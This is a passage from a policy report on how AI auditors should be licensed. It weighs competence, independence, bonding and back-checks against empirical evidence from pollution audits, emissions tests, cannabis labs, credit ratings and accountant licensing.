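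| Illinois | No financial interest in either direction (not specified); staff conflicts disclosed, results certified (declared) | "Demonstrated competence" (whatever the developer accepts, probably documents) | None |

All six schemes have criteria for honesty and competence, but the three American laws of 2026 leave out solvency. The schemes that require solvency get good proof of it. The proof of competence varies far more. ISO requires somebody to watch new auditors at work, while Nevada may accept a signature. None of the schemes requires a certifier to find a fault that the examiner already knows about.

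Several rules name a quality that the certifier only has to declare. Nevada's applicants vouch for their own expertise, and California's registered auditors vouch for their skills and independence in a report that only the client must receive. Such a declaration gives an authority grounds to punish a certifier that lies, but it is weak evidence that the certifier is honest. Illinois's law requires "demonstrated" competence, but the auditor demonstrates this to the developer that is hiring it. In the EU, a public authority must first be satisfied that the certifier qualifies, and it must send the Commission an "attestation of competence", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*.

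People who want to improve these rules disagree about which column should take priority. The four views below differ partly in emphasis, and some people hold more than one.

### Competence first

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups argued for credentials in a letter opposing AB 1405. A July 2026 committee analysis for the California State Assembly quotes the letter at length. The groups wrote that it matters "perhaps even more" for auditors to be certified professionals, independent and bound by standards, than for them to be third parties. They envisioned a profession like accounting, in which auditors would need a certificate of expertise, owe their clients confidentiality, and face legal consequences for negligence or misconduct. Courts and investors would have clear standards for judging their reports.

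On this view, a register without such standards could do harm. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a hearing on an earlier draft, the Chamber's witness warned that a registry would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Chamber and its allies represent companies that auditors would examine, and their argument also supports delay. But the worry is reasonable if buyers take registration as a mark of quality.

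Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI reaches a similar view. In Fathom's essay, Brown picks accreditation as the first infrastructure to build, because clients cannot tell who can do the work. Large companies currently call one of a handful of well-known evaluators. A meaningful credential would help them find the others.

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) adds that the accounting profession worked out rules on independence decades ago. These rules accompany ISAE 3000, an international standard for professional opinions on matters other than a company's past accounts. The European Commission modelled audits of very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act on this standard. According to Brown, the big accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but the field struggled to assess how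 the platforms' algorithms behaved. If that is right, stricter independence rules would have done little to improve those audits. BABL AI lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000 and runs its own certification for auditors, so Brown has a commercial interest in the argument as well as experience of the work.

Brown, however, attributes much of the difficulty to missing criteria, which a licence cannot supply. An auditor can test the claim that a hiring system selects job applicants from different groups at rates that differ by no more than a stated amount, but not the claim that the system "is fair". Without such agreed criteria, an examiner has no clear basis for marking a licence applicant's answers.

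Evaluators also have to invent tests. In Fathom's essay, Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes a carmaker that feared its AI system would distract drivers. No existing benchmark covered this, so Chowdhury's team devised a test. A credential for running standard tests might be weak evidence that someone can devise new ones.

The competence view also needs an approver that can recognise competence. When SB 813 would have given this task to a commission of seven, the Chamber itself objected that no seven people could have enough expertise in healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and all the other fields that use AI. Legislators dropped the commission, but the Government Operations Agency now has to find that expertise, probably in the working groups that the law requires.

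### Independence first

A certifier that finds a dangerous fault and keeps quiet may do more harm than having no certifier, because its certificate reassures people. Those who put independence first therefore look first at any reasons a certifier has to keep quiet.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, reflects this concern. The text published by CalMatters sets six standards of conduct for auditors, of which four deal with ties to the client, one with impartial judgement and one with skill. At the 2025 hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses rely on. Investors trust those accounts partly because someone outside the company has given an opinion on them. After the signing, MLex (2026) reported that policymakers increasingly do not want AI companies to grade themselves.

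AB 1405 does not regulate the audit fee, though, and many critics worry about that fee. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which sells audits, concedes in Fathom's essay that people will always suspect a loss of impartiality when the client pays. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private assessors that have contracts with the companies they assess.

Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in June 2026, in a framework that the Assembly analysis quotes. Evaluators would not be allowed a financial interest in the developer, and the people conducting the review could not have major conflicts of interest. Governments would fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depended on any one developer. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, stating where it disagreed. It could also publish concerns about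 how the developer behaved during the review, as long as it protected confidential information.

If five developers each pay $2 million a year into a fund that pays the evaluators, an evaluator that criticises one developer keeps its income. But Anthropic's proposal also has each developer engage its own evaluator, so an evaluator might still soften a report to be hired again. For some systems under the EU's Digital Omnibus, the provider pays the notified body but the Commission chooses it. Both sources of pressure would be removed only if the developer neither chose nor paid the evaluator.

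Anthropic, a developer that such evaluators would examine, wants them to meet published standards as well as be independent, and suggests exploring a licence. In the same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by a "qualified third party", modelled on aviation. The company had been more tentative in 2024, when it recommended that government and industry try out testing schemes before deciding what to require.

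Few people can afford to be independent evaluators yet. Chowdhury calls it "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator in such an undeveloped field, and Fathom says that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might have to assess.

### Financial backing first

Almost no one in the AI debate says outright that a certifier's finances should come first. In practice, Nevada's licence comes closest to putting them first, because the bond is the only substantial requirement for every applicant.

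There is a good argument for this approach when the regulator knows little about the technology, as Nevada's DMV admitted in 2012. Officials who cannot judge a certifier's skill can still require it to find an insurer or surety willing to back it. That company risks its own money, so it has a reason to ask about the certifier's methods and staff. A careless certifier would pay more for cover or fail to get any. If a bad certificate caused harm, there would also be money for the victims, which requiring a diploma or a conflict-of-interest form does not provide.

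Brown wants specialist insurance for AI auditors, "really built for the profession", instead of general policies for professional errors. In its letter, the Chamber supports the related idea that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. Both would keep the test of competence.

The effect on behaviour depends on the amounts at stake and the chance of having to pay. Suppose a certifier cares only about money and would lose a $100,000 contract by reporting a fault. With a $500,000 bond, it would report the fault only if it thought the chance of forfeiting the whole bond by staying silent was above 20%. If the chance were 2%, the bond would have to exceed $5 million. Insurance may have a weaker effect than a bond, because the insurer bears most of the loss and can respond only by raising the premium or refusing to renew.

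Insurers also need a way to tell careful certifiers from careless ones. Fathom points out that insurers have little basis for pricing certifiers' work while liability remains unsettled. They might therefore charge every certifier about the same, which would give certifiers no reason to take more care.

Liability can also drive good certifiers away. Fathom warns that open-ended liability discourages people from entering the field, and Chowdhury considers legal protection for independent evaluators one of the most useful things a legislature could provide. Fathom says it wants to make obligations clear without excusing shoddy work. The much broader legal shield in the federal discussion draft would attract certifiers, but it would also remove most of the financial pressure that this view relies on.

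### Checking the work afterwards

The fourth view is that approvers learn too little from applications to justify spending most of their effort on them. An application describes a certifier before any client has put pressure on it, whereas a back-check examines its paid work. Approvers could therefore admit most applicants, repeat a sample of their work and remove those whose reports proved wrong. This would give new firms with able staff but no track record a chance to prove themselves.

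The federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan comes closest to this among current proposals. In addition to requiring the repeat audits and allowing the revocations described earlier, it would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation review the results of IVOs' audits and publish periodic summaries of the findings. But the draft also has a demanding entry test, so its sponsors evidently want both. Sullivan makes the related argument that someone outside the relationship must confirm an auditor's independence, though he has accreditation bodies in mind, and they seldom repeat an audit. Anthropic's plan to publish evaluators' reviews would also help, because other experts could look for mistakes in them.

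The chance of catching a dishonest certifier depends on how many reports the regulator repeats. Suppose a certifier writes 40 reports a year and falsifies four. If the regulator repeats a random 5% of all reports, and a repeat always exposes a false one, the chance of catching the certifier that year is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Repeating 20% raises the chance to about 59%. If a certifier has only three or four large clients, a random sample might miss every false report for years, so the regulator would probably have to repeat most of that certifier's work.

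The main objection to a back-check is that it comes after the certificate. That may be tolerable for a hiring tool but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A second assessment is also useful only if it is more accurate than the first, or at least independent of it. AI systems are hard to retest because, as Fathom notes, the same input can produce different outputs, and a system may behave differently a month after it passed. A regulator that got a different result would need to confirm that it had tested the same version and run the test enough times to rule out chance.

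### Would strict licensing leave too few certifiers?

Each of these views implies demands that some certifiers could not meet, and there may be few certifiers anyway. The trade groups wrote in their letter that the supply of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and that there were not enough resources for complex audits. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, wrote that demand for AI auditors far exceeded the supply of qualified people and that governments could not assume the capacity would exist. They expected competition for those people to make audits slower and more expensive. More training schemes have appeared since, but Brown still lists technical skill among the profession's main gaps in 2026.

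The effect of a shortage depends on what happens to the systems that nobody has time to assess. Suppose there are ten certifiers, each able to assess ten systems a year, and 20 of the 100 systems on the market are faulty. Four of the certifiers catch 80% of faults, and the other six catch only 20%. A strict licence admits only the four better ones. The table assumes that faults are spread evenly, that sound systems always pass, and that developers do not sell a system that has failed.

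| Rule | Faulty systems with a certificate | Faulty systems sold without one | Sound systems that have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict licence, certificate optional | 1.6 | 12 | 0 |
| Strict licence, certificate compulsory | 1.6 | 0 | 48 |

The strict licence removes most of the false certificates, whether certificates are optional or compulsory. If they are optional, slightly more faulty systems reach the market than before, 13.6 against 11.2, because even the weak certifiers caught a few, though buyers can see that those systems have no certificate. If certificates are compulsory, very few faulty systems get through, but 48 sound ones are held up. Real rules take both approaches. A biometric system that needs a notified body has to wait for one, whereas the EU's code of practice lets a developer release an advanced model if it has searched for a qualified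 evaluator and found none.

Despite the shortage, Faveri and colleagues want policymakers to set a minimum standard, because they expect organisations that train and certify auditors to compete by offering quicker and cheaper credentials. They also want public money spent on training. Britain has started to do something similar. Brown reports that it committed £11 million to an AI assurance fund in 2025 and is helping to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework.

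Governments can also phase the requirements in. ISO/IEC 42006 temporarily lets information security audit experience count in place of AI audit experience, and California's registration rule starts in 2029. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028 or, for a developer that qualifies later, 90 days after it qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Unless people use the delay to train, it will only postpone the shortage.

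Testing teams instead of individuals would exclude fewer people. A note in ISO/IEC 42006, reproduced by NABCB, says that one person may not have all the skills an audit needs. Brown similarly observes that, across the field, people trained in assurance often lack technical skills and technical people often lack training in assurance. A licence that required both in one person would exclude most of each group, but one that required both in a team would encourage the two groups to work together. Regulators can also avoid wasting existing capacity by accepting audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, as CalMatters' text of SB 813 directs California's agency to do where practicable.

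The shortage may matter less for the most advanced models, because they may need few audits for now. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the frontier AI laws of California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors but do not require an audit. Illinois does require one, but its law covers only very large developers, so a few good teams might be enough for now. But these audits are the hardest to do well, and demand for them may grow quickly. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

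### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that somebody could, in principle, find out:

- Do certifiers that fail mostly miss faults, or do they find them and keep quiet? Competence deserves priority in the first case and independence in the second.
- Do rules against shareholdings, consulting and job offers make reports more truthful while the client still chooses and pays the certifier? If they make little difference, the case for pooled funding or outside appointment becomes stronger.
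- Are certifiers with better degrees, more experience or accreditation actually better at finding faults?
- Do certifiers take more care when a bad report could cost them money, and can insurers tell the careful ones apart?
- Does repeating a certifier's work improve its later reports, and can a regulator do this before a false certificate causes serious harm?
- How many able certifiers would a given rule exclude, and how soon could others replace them?

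## Do independence rules make certifiers honest?

On the evidence so far, independence rules make certifiers only somewhat more honest. They usually forbid ties a certifier doesn't need, such as shares in a client, a consulting contract or a job offer, but they rarely limit the client's power to choose, pay and replace the certifier.

Most of the good research is about who chooses and pays the certifier. It comes from pollution audits, car inspections, cannabis laboratories and bond ratings, where researchers could compare a certifier's verdict with a second measurement or a rival's verdict.

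### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside firm audit them every year. The firm visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board can fine the plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of these audits in a two-year experiment with the Board, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

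Gujarat already screened its auditors. An audit team needed four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two needed a year's experience in environmental management. The Board recertified each team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a limit that ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks. An auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification.

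Even so, the Board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants hired and paid the auditors themselves, and they shopped around. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

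### The reform

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random 233 of them came under a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
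- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, without having warned the auditors that they might. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

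| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, as the colleges measured them | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, as the auditors reported them | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

These percentages are approximate because they combine several of the researchers' regression estimates. They imply that auditors discovered and reported at most 35% of violations under the old system (15.5 / 44.3) and at most 86% under the reform (33.1 / 38.5). The true shares could be lower because some reported violations may have been false alarms.

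The readings for chimney dust suggest that auditors were making numbers up. Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of these readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit, where the auditors had reported 7%. An honest auditor with poor equipment would make mistakes in both directions and would have no reason to report so many readings just under the limit. Under the reform, auditors still put 39% of dust readings in the band when the colleges found 14% there, so false reporting fell a great deal but did not stop.

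Plants under the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants'. The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The Board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from a truthful report. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

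### One certification, two kinds of report

In 2009, 9 of the 42 audit firms in the experiment worked under both systems at the same time, and in 2010, 15 of 34 did. The Board had certified them all on the same terms, and a firm's certification was the same whichever kind of plant it audited.

Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings from reformed plants with its readings from other plants, and found that those from reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the result cannot be due to better firms volunteering for the reform. The firms evidently could measure pollution, because they did it when someone else assigned, paid and checked them, so a stricter test of credentials would not have screened any of them out.

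This comparison has two weaknesses. First, it uses only the auditors' reports. When the researchers compared each firm's reports with the back-checks, they found a similar improvement but had too few readings to rule out chance (p = 0.12). Second, a firm might have sent its better teams to the reformed plants, although every team had to meet the same technical standards.

The reform probably improved both discovery and reporting, the two parts of DeAngelo's formula, rather than honesty alone, because the higher fee paid for real measurements. An auditor that never takes a sample is dishonest about its work, but it isn't hiding a violation it has found, because it doesn't know whether the plant is breaking the law.

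### Which change made the difference

The researchers tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They therefore can't attribute the improvement to any single change, such as random assignment, central payment or back-checks, only to the package as a whole.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get rehired. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still could not afford to take the measurements.

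The evidence on two parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but they take it as a sign that the bonus worked. They also found that firms became more accurate at plants outside the reform after a recent back-check there, perhaps because they realised a check could happen anywhere.

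Extra income was probably not enough to make auditors honest. An audit firm that worked under both systems had the extra money no matter which plant it visited, yet it reported less pollution for the plants that had hired it directly.

The reform also let audit firms keep selling environmental consulting, and plants in both groups could still buy it, according to *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013). In 2010, 44% of the plants outside the reform hired a consultant, and on average they paid more for consulting than for an audit. Reports became much more truthful without a ban on consulting. A ban might have improved them further, and the experiment cannot show what would happen if a regulator dropped the independence rules it already has.

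### Car inspections at a fixed price

Fixing the fee does little if the client can still choose another certifier. New York State sets the price of a car emissions test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 in the rest of the state, but drivers choose the station. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations from 2007 to 2010. After allowing for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage, they found that a station's pass rate rose by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points for each extra rival within 0.2 miles.

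The effect is small relative to the average pass rate of 93%. But only 7% of cars fail, so with each additional rival, roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail passes instead.

Bennett and colleagues made two comparisons that count against innocent explanations for why stations in areas with many competitors pass more cars, such as shorter queues and more time for proper repairs. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby. The effect also appeared in cars built before 2001, which were easier to pass fraudulently because of a looser testing rule, but hardly at all in newer ones. The study is observational, but innocent causes are unlikely to have produced both patterns.

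Failing a car costs the station money because the owner is 11% less likely to come back the following year. Most stations also do repairs, and servicing one car can bring in more than $2,000 a year, far more than the test. This case gives some support to conventional independence rules, such as a ban on repairs by testing stations. But Bennett and colleagues did not compare stations that do repairs with stations that only test, so the effect of a ban is unknown.

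Inspectors also adapt to the station where they work. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, used over three million tests from a northern US state to follow 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one station. They judged each station's leniency by its other inspectors' tests. When an inspector went to a station with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher, the inspector's own pass rate rose almost at once by about 1.8 points.

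The inspector's training could hardly have changed in that time, so the workplace is the likelier cause. But 1.8 points out of 10 is modest. Inspectors seem to have kept most of their habits when they moved, so screening individuals could still help somewhat if a regulator can find out what their habits are. The inspectors chose their own jobs, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

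Pierce and Snyder also cite research from California in which private stations were markedly more lenient than state-run ones. Inspectors can get a car to pass when they need it to. Pierce and Snyder found in a later paper, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### Cannabis laboratories

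Cannabis flower with more THC, the compound that makes people high, sells for more, so growers want high THC results, and they can often choose which laboratory does the testing. *Uncomfortably high* (Schwabe et al., 2023), a study of inflated THC figures on retail labels, describes growers "lab shopping" for the highest result.

Published THC figures for legal cannabis are consistent with some laboratories inflating results to please growers. Zoorob (2021), in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, found that laboratories in Nevada and Washington State reported unusually many products just above 20% THC and unusually few just below. Only some laboratories showed this jump, even when the products came from the same growers. Jikomes and Zoorob (2018), in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*,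 found that some laboratories in the state consistently reported higher cannabinoid levels than others, and that differences in growers and strains did not explain the gap.

When two laboratories disagree, independent measurements can help show which one is wrong. *Commercial cannabis product testing* (2026) reports retests of 74 Colorado products, whose labels overstated THC overall. In the paper's 2025 version, only flower differed significantly from its label once the researchers allowed for the 15% error that Colorado permits.

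Regulators have also accused particular laboratories of fraud. The Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board suspended Praxis Laboratory, which the state had certified (*More than 1200 sample tests given elevated THC potency results by lab*). The board found that Praxis had falsified data to produce high THC results and that its owner had tried to destroy the evidence. Michigan's regulator closed the laboratory Viridis after similar allegations, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan marijuana testing lab closed after allegations of inflated potency levels*. Viridis says the state targeted it unfairly.

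It is harder to say how often laboratories with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation do this. California requires this accreditation and participation in proficiency tests for its cannabis laboratories, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Testing laboratories*. The department cancelled the licence of California Cannabis Testing Labs, alleging that it had faked pesticide test records and retested samples to get inflated THC levels, according to the account of the department's letter in MJBizDaily's *California regulators revoke marijuana testing lab license over fake results*. The laboratory's licence was provisional, and it is unclear whether it was accredited at the time.

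Accreditation might not stop this kind of fraud, because a proficiency test shows little about how honestly a laboratory reports to paying customers. *Peer-review Blinded Assay Test (P-BAT)* (2025) proposes blind retesting for cannabis laboratories instead.

### Who pays for bond ratings

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but most now charge the company that issues the bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made this change in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's. For those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged issuers.

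Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P. When S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P became more generous only with bonds where it had more reason to be, either because it could expect larger fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. This is good evidence that who pays a certifier affects its verdicts, but it doesn't prove that the later ratings were less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before.

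Someone has to pay the certifier, and a new payer may have its own reasons to want a false report. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make it costly for some investors to hold bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating lets them buy a riskier bond that pays more. If certifiers were paid from a pool of money, whoever ran the pool would need to want accurate reports.

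The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends letting credit rating agencies charge the issuers whose securities they rate. It points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets of the 2008–2009 financial crisis. This suggests that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but every rating could still have been too high.

Bond ratings also provide some evidence for the usual ban on shareholdings. After Moody's became a listed company in 2000, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these two investors had important investments. The difference grew with the size of the investment and how long they had held it.

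A ban on owning shares therefore addresses a real source of bias, but a ban covering only the certifier's own shareholdings would miss the bias at Moody's. That bias concerned companies that shared an investor with Moody's. Illinois's loosely worded ban on financial interests may or may not cover an investor that owns part of both an AI auditor and a developer. None of these studies tests a ban on job offers.

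### Whether reputation keeps certifiers honest

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that certifiers have good reason to report honestly even when it displeases a client, because a certifier that sells false reports will eventually lose the trust that makes its reports worth buying.

Gujarat provides an unusually direct test because the back-checks showed how accurate each firm was. In their companion paper, Duflo and colleagues assessed 17 firms that plants had hired directly. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by more than chance could explain, and the other two were about right. The worst firm's readings were too low by 1.5 standard deviations.

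Firms in the upper quarter for accuracy charged about 12% more than those in the lower quarter, though with so few firms this could be chance. Their clients also received about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the Board that they had little to hide. The head of the Board said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

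Reputation can support a few honest firms if some clients have good results to show and the regulator knows whom to believe. It did not keep the whole market honest, because most plants wanted a lenient auditor, and an auditor can also have a reputation for leniency. In New York, Bennett and colleagues found that new stations, which had to win customers, responded much more strongly to nearby rivals than established stations did. New stations with no rivals were stricter than average.

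Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation may work better when a few large firms dominate, since each has more to lose. But they add that recent American experience shows even very concentrated markets can produce unreliable reports if nobody oversees them. More competition may not help either. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which a third bond-rating agency pushed ratings up when it entered the market.

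Reputation also depends on somebody noticing bad work. In March 2026 a group of anonymous former customers called DeepDelver accused Delve, a company that sells software for passing security audits, of faking much of the process. In *Delve*, the group alleges that the company supplied invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and that auditors broke independence rules by signing reports that Delve had in effect written. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations cover SOC 2 reports, which describe a company's security controls, and certification to ISO 27001, the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001.

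Delve denies the claims and says it does not issue compliance reports itself. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked it to leave, citing a breakdown of trust. That does not settle whether the audits were fake, and it is unclear whether the certifiers involved were accredited.

If the allegations are true, the auditors' duty to be independent did not prevent hundreds of worthless reports, and the companies that relied on them did not notice. Corporate Compliance Insights writes that the group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and found 493 of them nearly identical. A customer who compared any two of those might have become suspicious, but each would normally see only one.

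## Do credentials predict who finds the faults?

An approver can judge applicants by their qualifications, their experience, or their performance on a task with a known answer. Licensing rules mostly rely on the first two because both leave records. But general education seems to predict very little about who finds faults, and training and practice in the particular task seem to predict only somewhat more. Performance on a test is the most direct evidence, although a good score does not guarantee good work for a client.

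### A fifth year of study for accountants

Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may audit American public companies. They used to need 120 semester hours of college, or about four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983, and every other American jurisdiction eventually did the same. The profession's institute claimed that the change would "ensure the quality of future audits".

*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) compares universities in states that had already adopted the rule with universities in states that had not yet done so. The rule cut the number of first-time CPA exam takers by about 15%, and it discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four sections at one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, but the difference between these declines could be due to chance. Losing the candidates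 who failed did little for quality, because people who fail the exam don't become CPAs anyway.

Barrios then used LinkedIn résumés to follow the careers of about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states. Among people of the same sex who started work in the same year, those who had met the 150-hour rule were promoted no faster, stayed no longer at their firms, and became partners no sooner. People with master's degrees were promoted faster, so the résumés were detailed enough to show some differences, though these people may have been more able to begin with.

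Promotion is an indirect measure of whether an accountant finds errors, since audit firms may also promote people for keeping clients happy. Barrios found that career outcomes and audit quality are correlated at the state level, but did not measure how many errors each accountant caught. The extra hours did not have to be in accounting, and most states left their accounting and business requirements unchanged. The study is therefore good evidence against requiring more education without specifying the subject, but weak evidence about requiring a specific course, such as one on testing AI models.

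The rule more clearly reduced the number of candidates. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others. According to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*, at least half the states are now creating routes to a licence that let experience replace some of the education.

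### Training and experience in factory audits

Clothing and toy brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits, underpayment and other violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare what different teams reported about the same place. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the best auditors got the worst factories.

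The average audit cited 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number changed with the team and the payer, other things being equal.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Best-trained member has taken one more course in audit skills | 0.14 more |
| A member has a graduate degree | No significant change |
| More of the team has trained in a certification scheme's rules | No significant change |
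| Longest-serving member has more years at the company | More, but by less with each year |
| A member has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Team has both men and women, instead of only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |

The courses in audit skills taught practical tasks, such as spotting a payroll that a factory had altered to hide underpayment. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses cited about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Training in the rules of a certification scheme, which sounds more like a credential, made no detectable difference. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, reports the same contrast between higher degrees and audit training.

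These effects are modest. Payment by the factory was associated with about the same drop in violations found as four fewer training courses. The study also cannot show whether a first degree matters, because nearly all the auditors had one. ISO/IEC 42006 requires AI auditors to have university-level education, but neither this study nor the accounting study tests that minimum.

### Telling detection from reporting

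Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors cited, which depends on both how many violations the auditors found and what share of those they reported. Training could increase either one, since a course may teach auditors how to find violations and also persuade them that they have a duty to report them.

Experienced auditors might notice more violations but report fewer. Short and colleagues cite research on government inspectors in which newcomers wrote up everything they saw, while experienced inspectors let minor violations pass. Short and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot identify which mechanism produced each effect. Nobody re-inspected the factories, so some of the extra violations might have been false alarms.

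Duflo and colleagues separated false reporting from incompetence in Gujarat by comparing the same audit firms' reports under two payment systems. Readings clustered just inside the legal limit, which also pointed to false reporting. A proficiency test involves no client, so a laboratory's mistakes on it are mostly failures of competence.

Factory audits would also allow a comparison between violations anyone can see, such as a blocked fire exit, and those that take skill to recognise, such as a doctored payroll. If training increased only the number of payroll violations reported, the most likely reason would be better detection. If it increased reports of both kinds equally, the trained auditors might just be more willing to write things down.

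### Accredited laboratories in proficiency tests

Proficiency tests allow a direct comparison of accredited and unaccredited laboratories. *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality* (Tack, Schuuring and colleagues, 2018) examined results for tests that look for genetic changes in tumours. Doctors use these tests to choose cancer drugs. The data covered several years for each test between 2010 and 2016. An error meant a wrong answer, such as missing a mutation or reporting one that wasn't there.

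In the table, a step up in volume means moving to the next size category, for example from 10–99 samples a year to 100–249.

| Test | Errors at accredited laboratories, compared with others | Errors with each step up in volume |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS, bowel cancer | 34% fewer, could be chance | 28% fewer |
| NRAS, bowel cancer | 38% fewer, could be chance | 36% fewer |
| EGFR, lung cancer | 45% fewer | 8% fewer, could be chance |
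| ALK, lung cancer, by fluorescent probe | 42% fewer, could be chance | 32% fewer |
| ALK, lung cancer, by antibody stain | 12% fewer, could be chance | 8% fewer, could be chance |
| ROS1, lung cancer, by fluorescent probe | 10% fewer, could be chance | 3% fewer, could be chance |
| ROS1, lung cancer, by antibody stain | 10% fewer, could be chance | 36% more |

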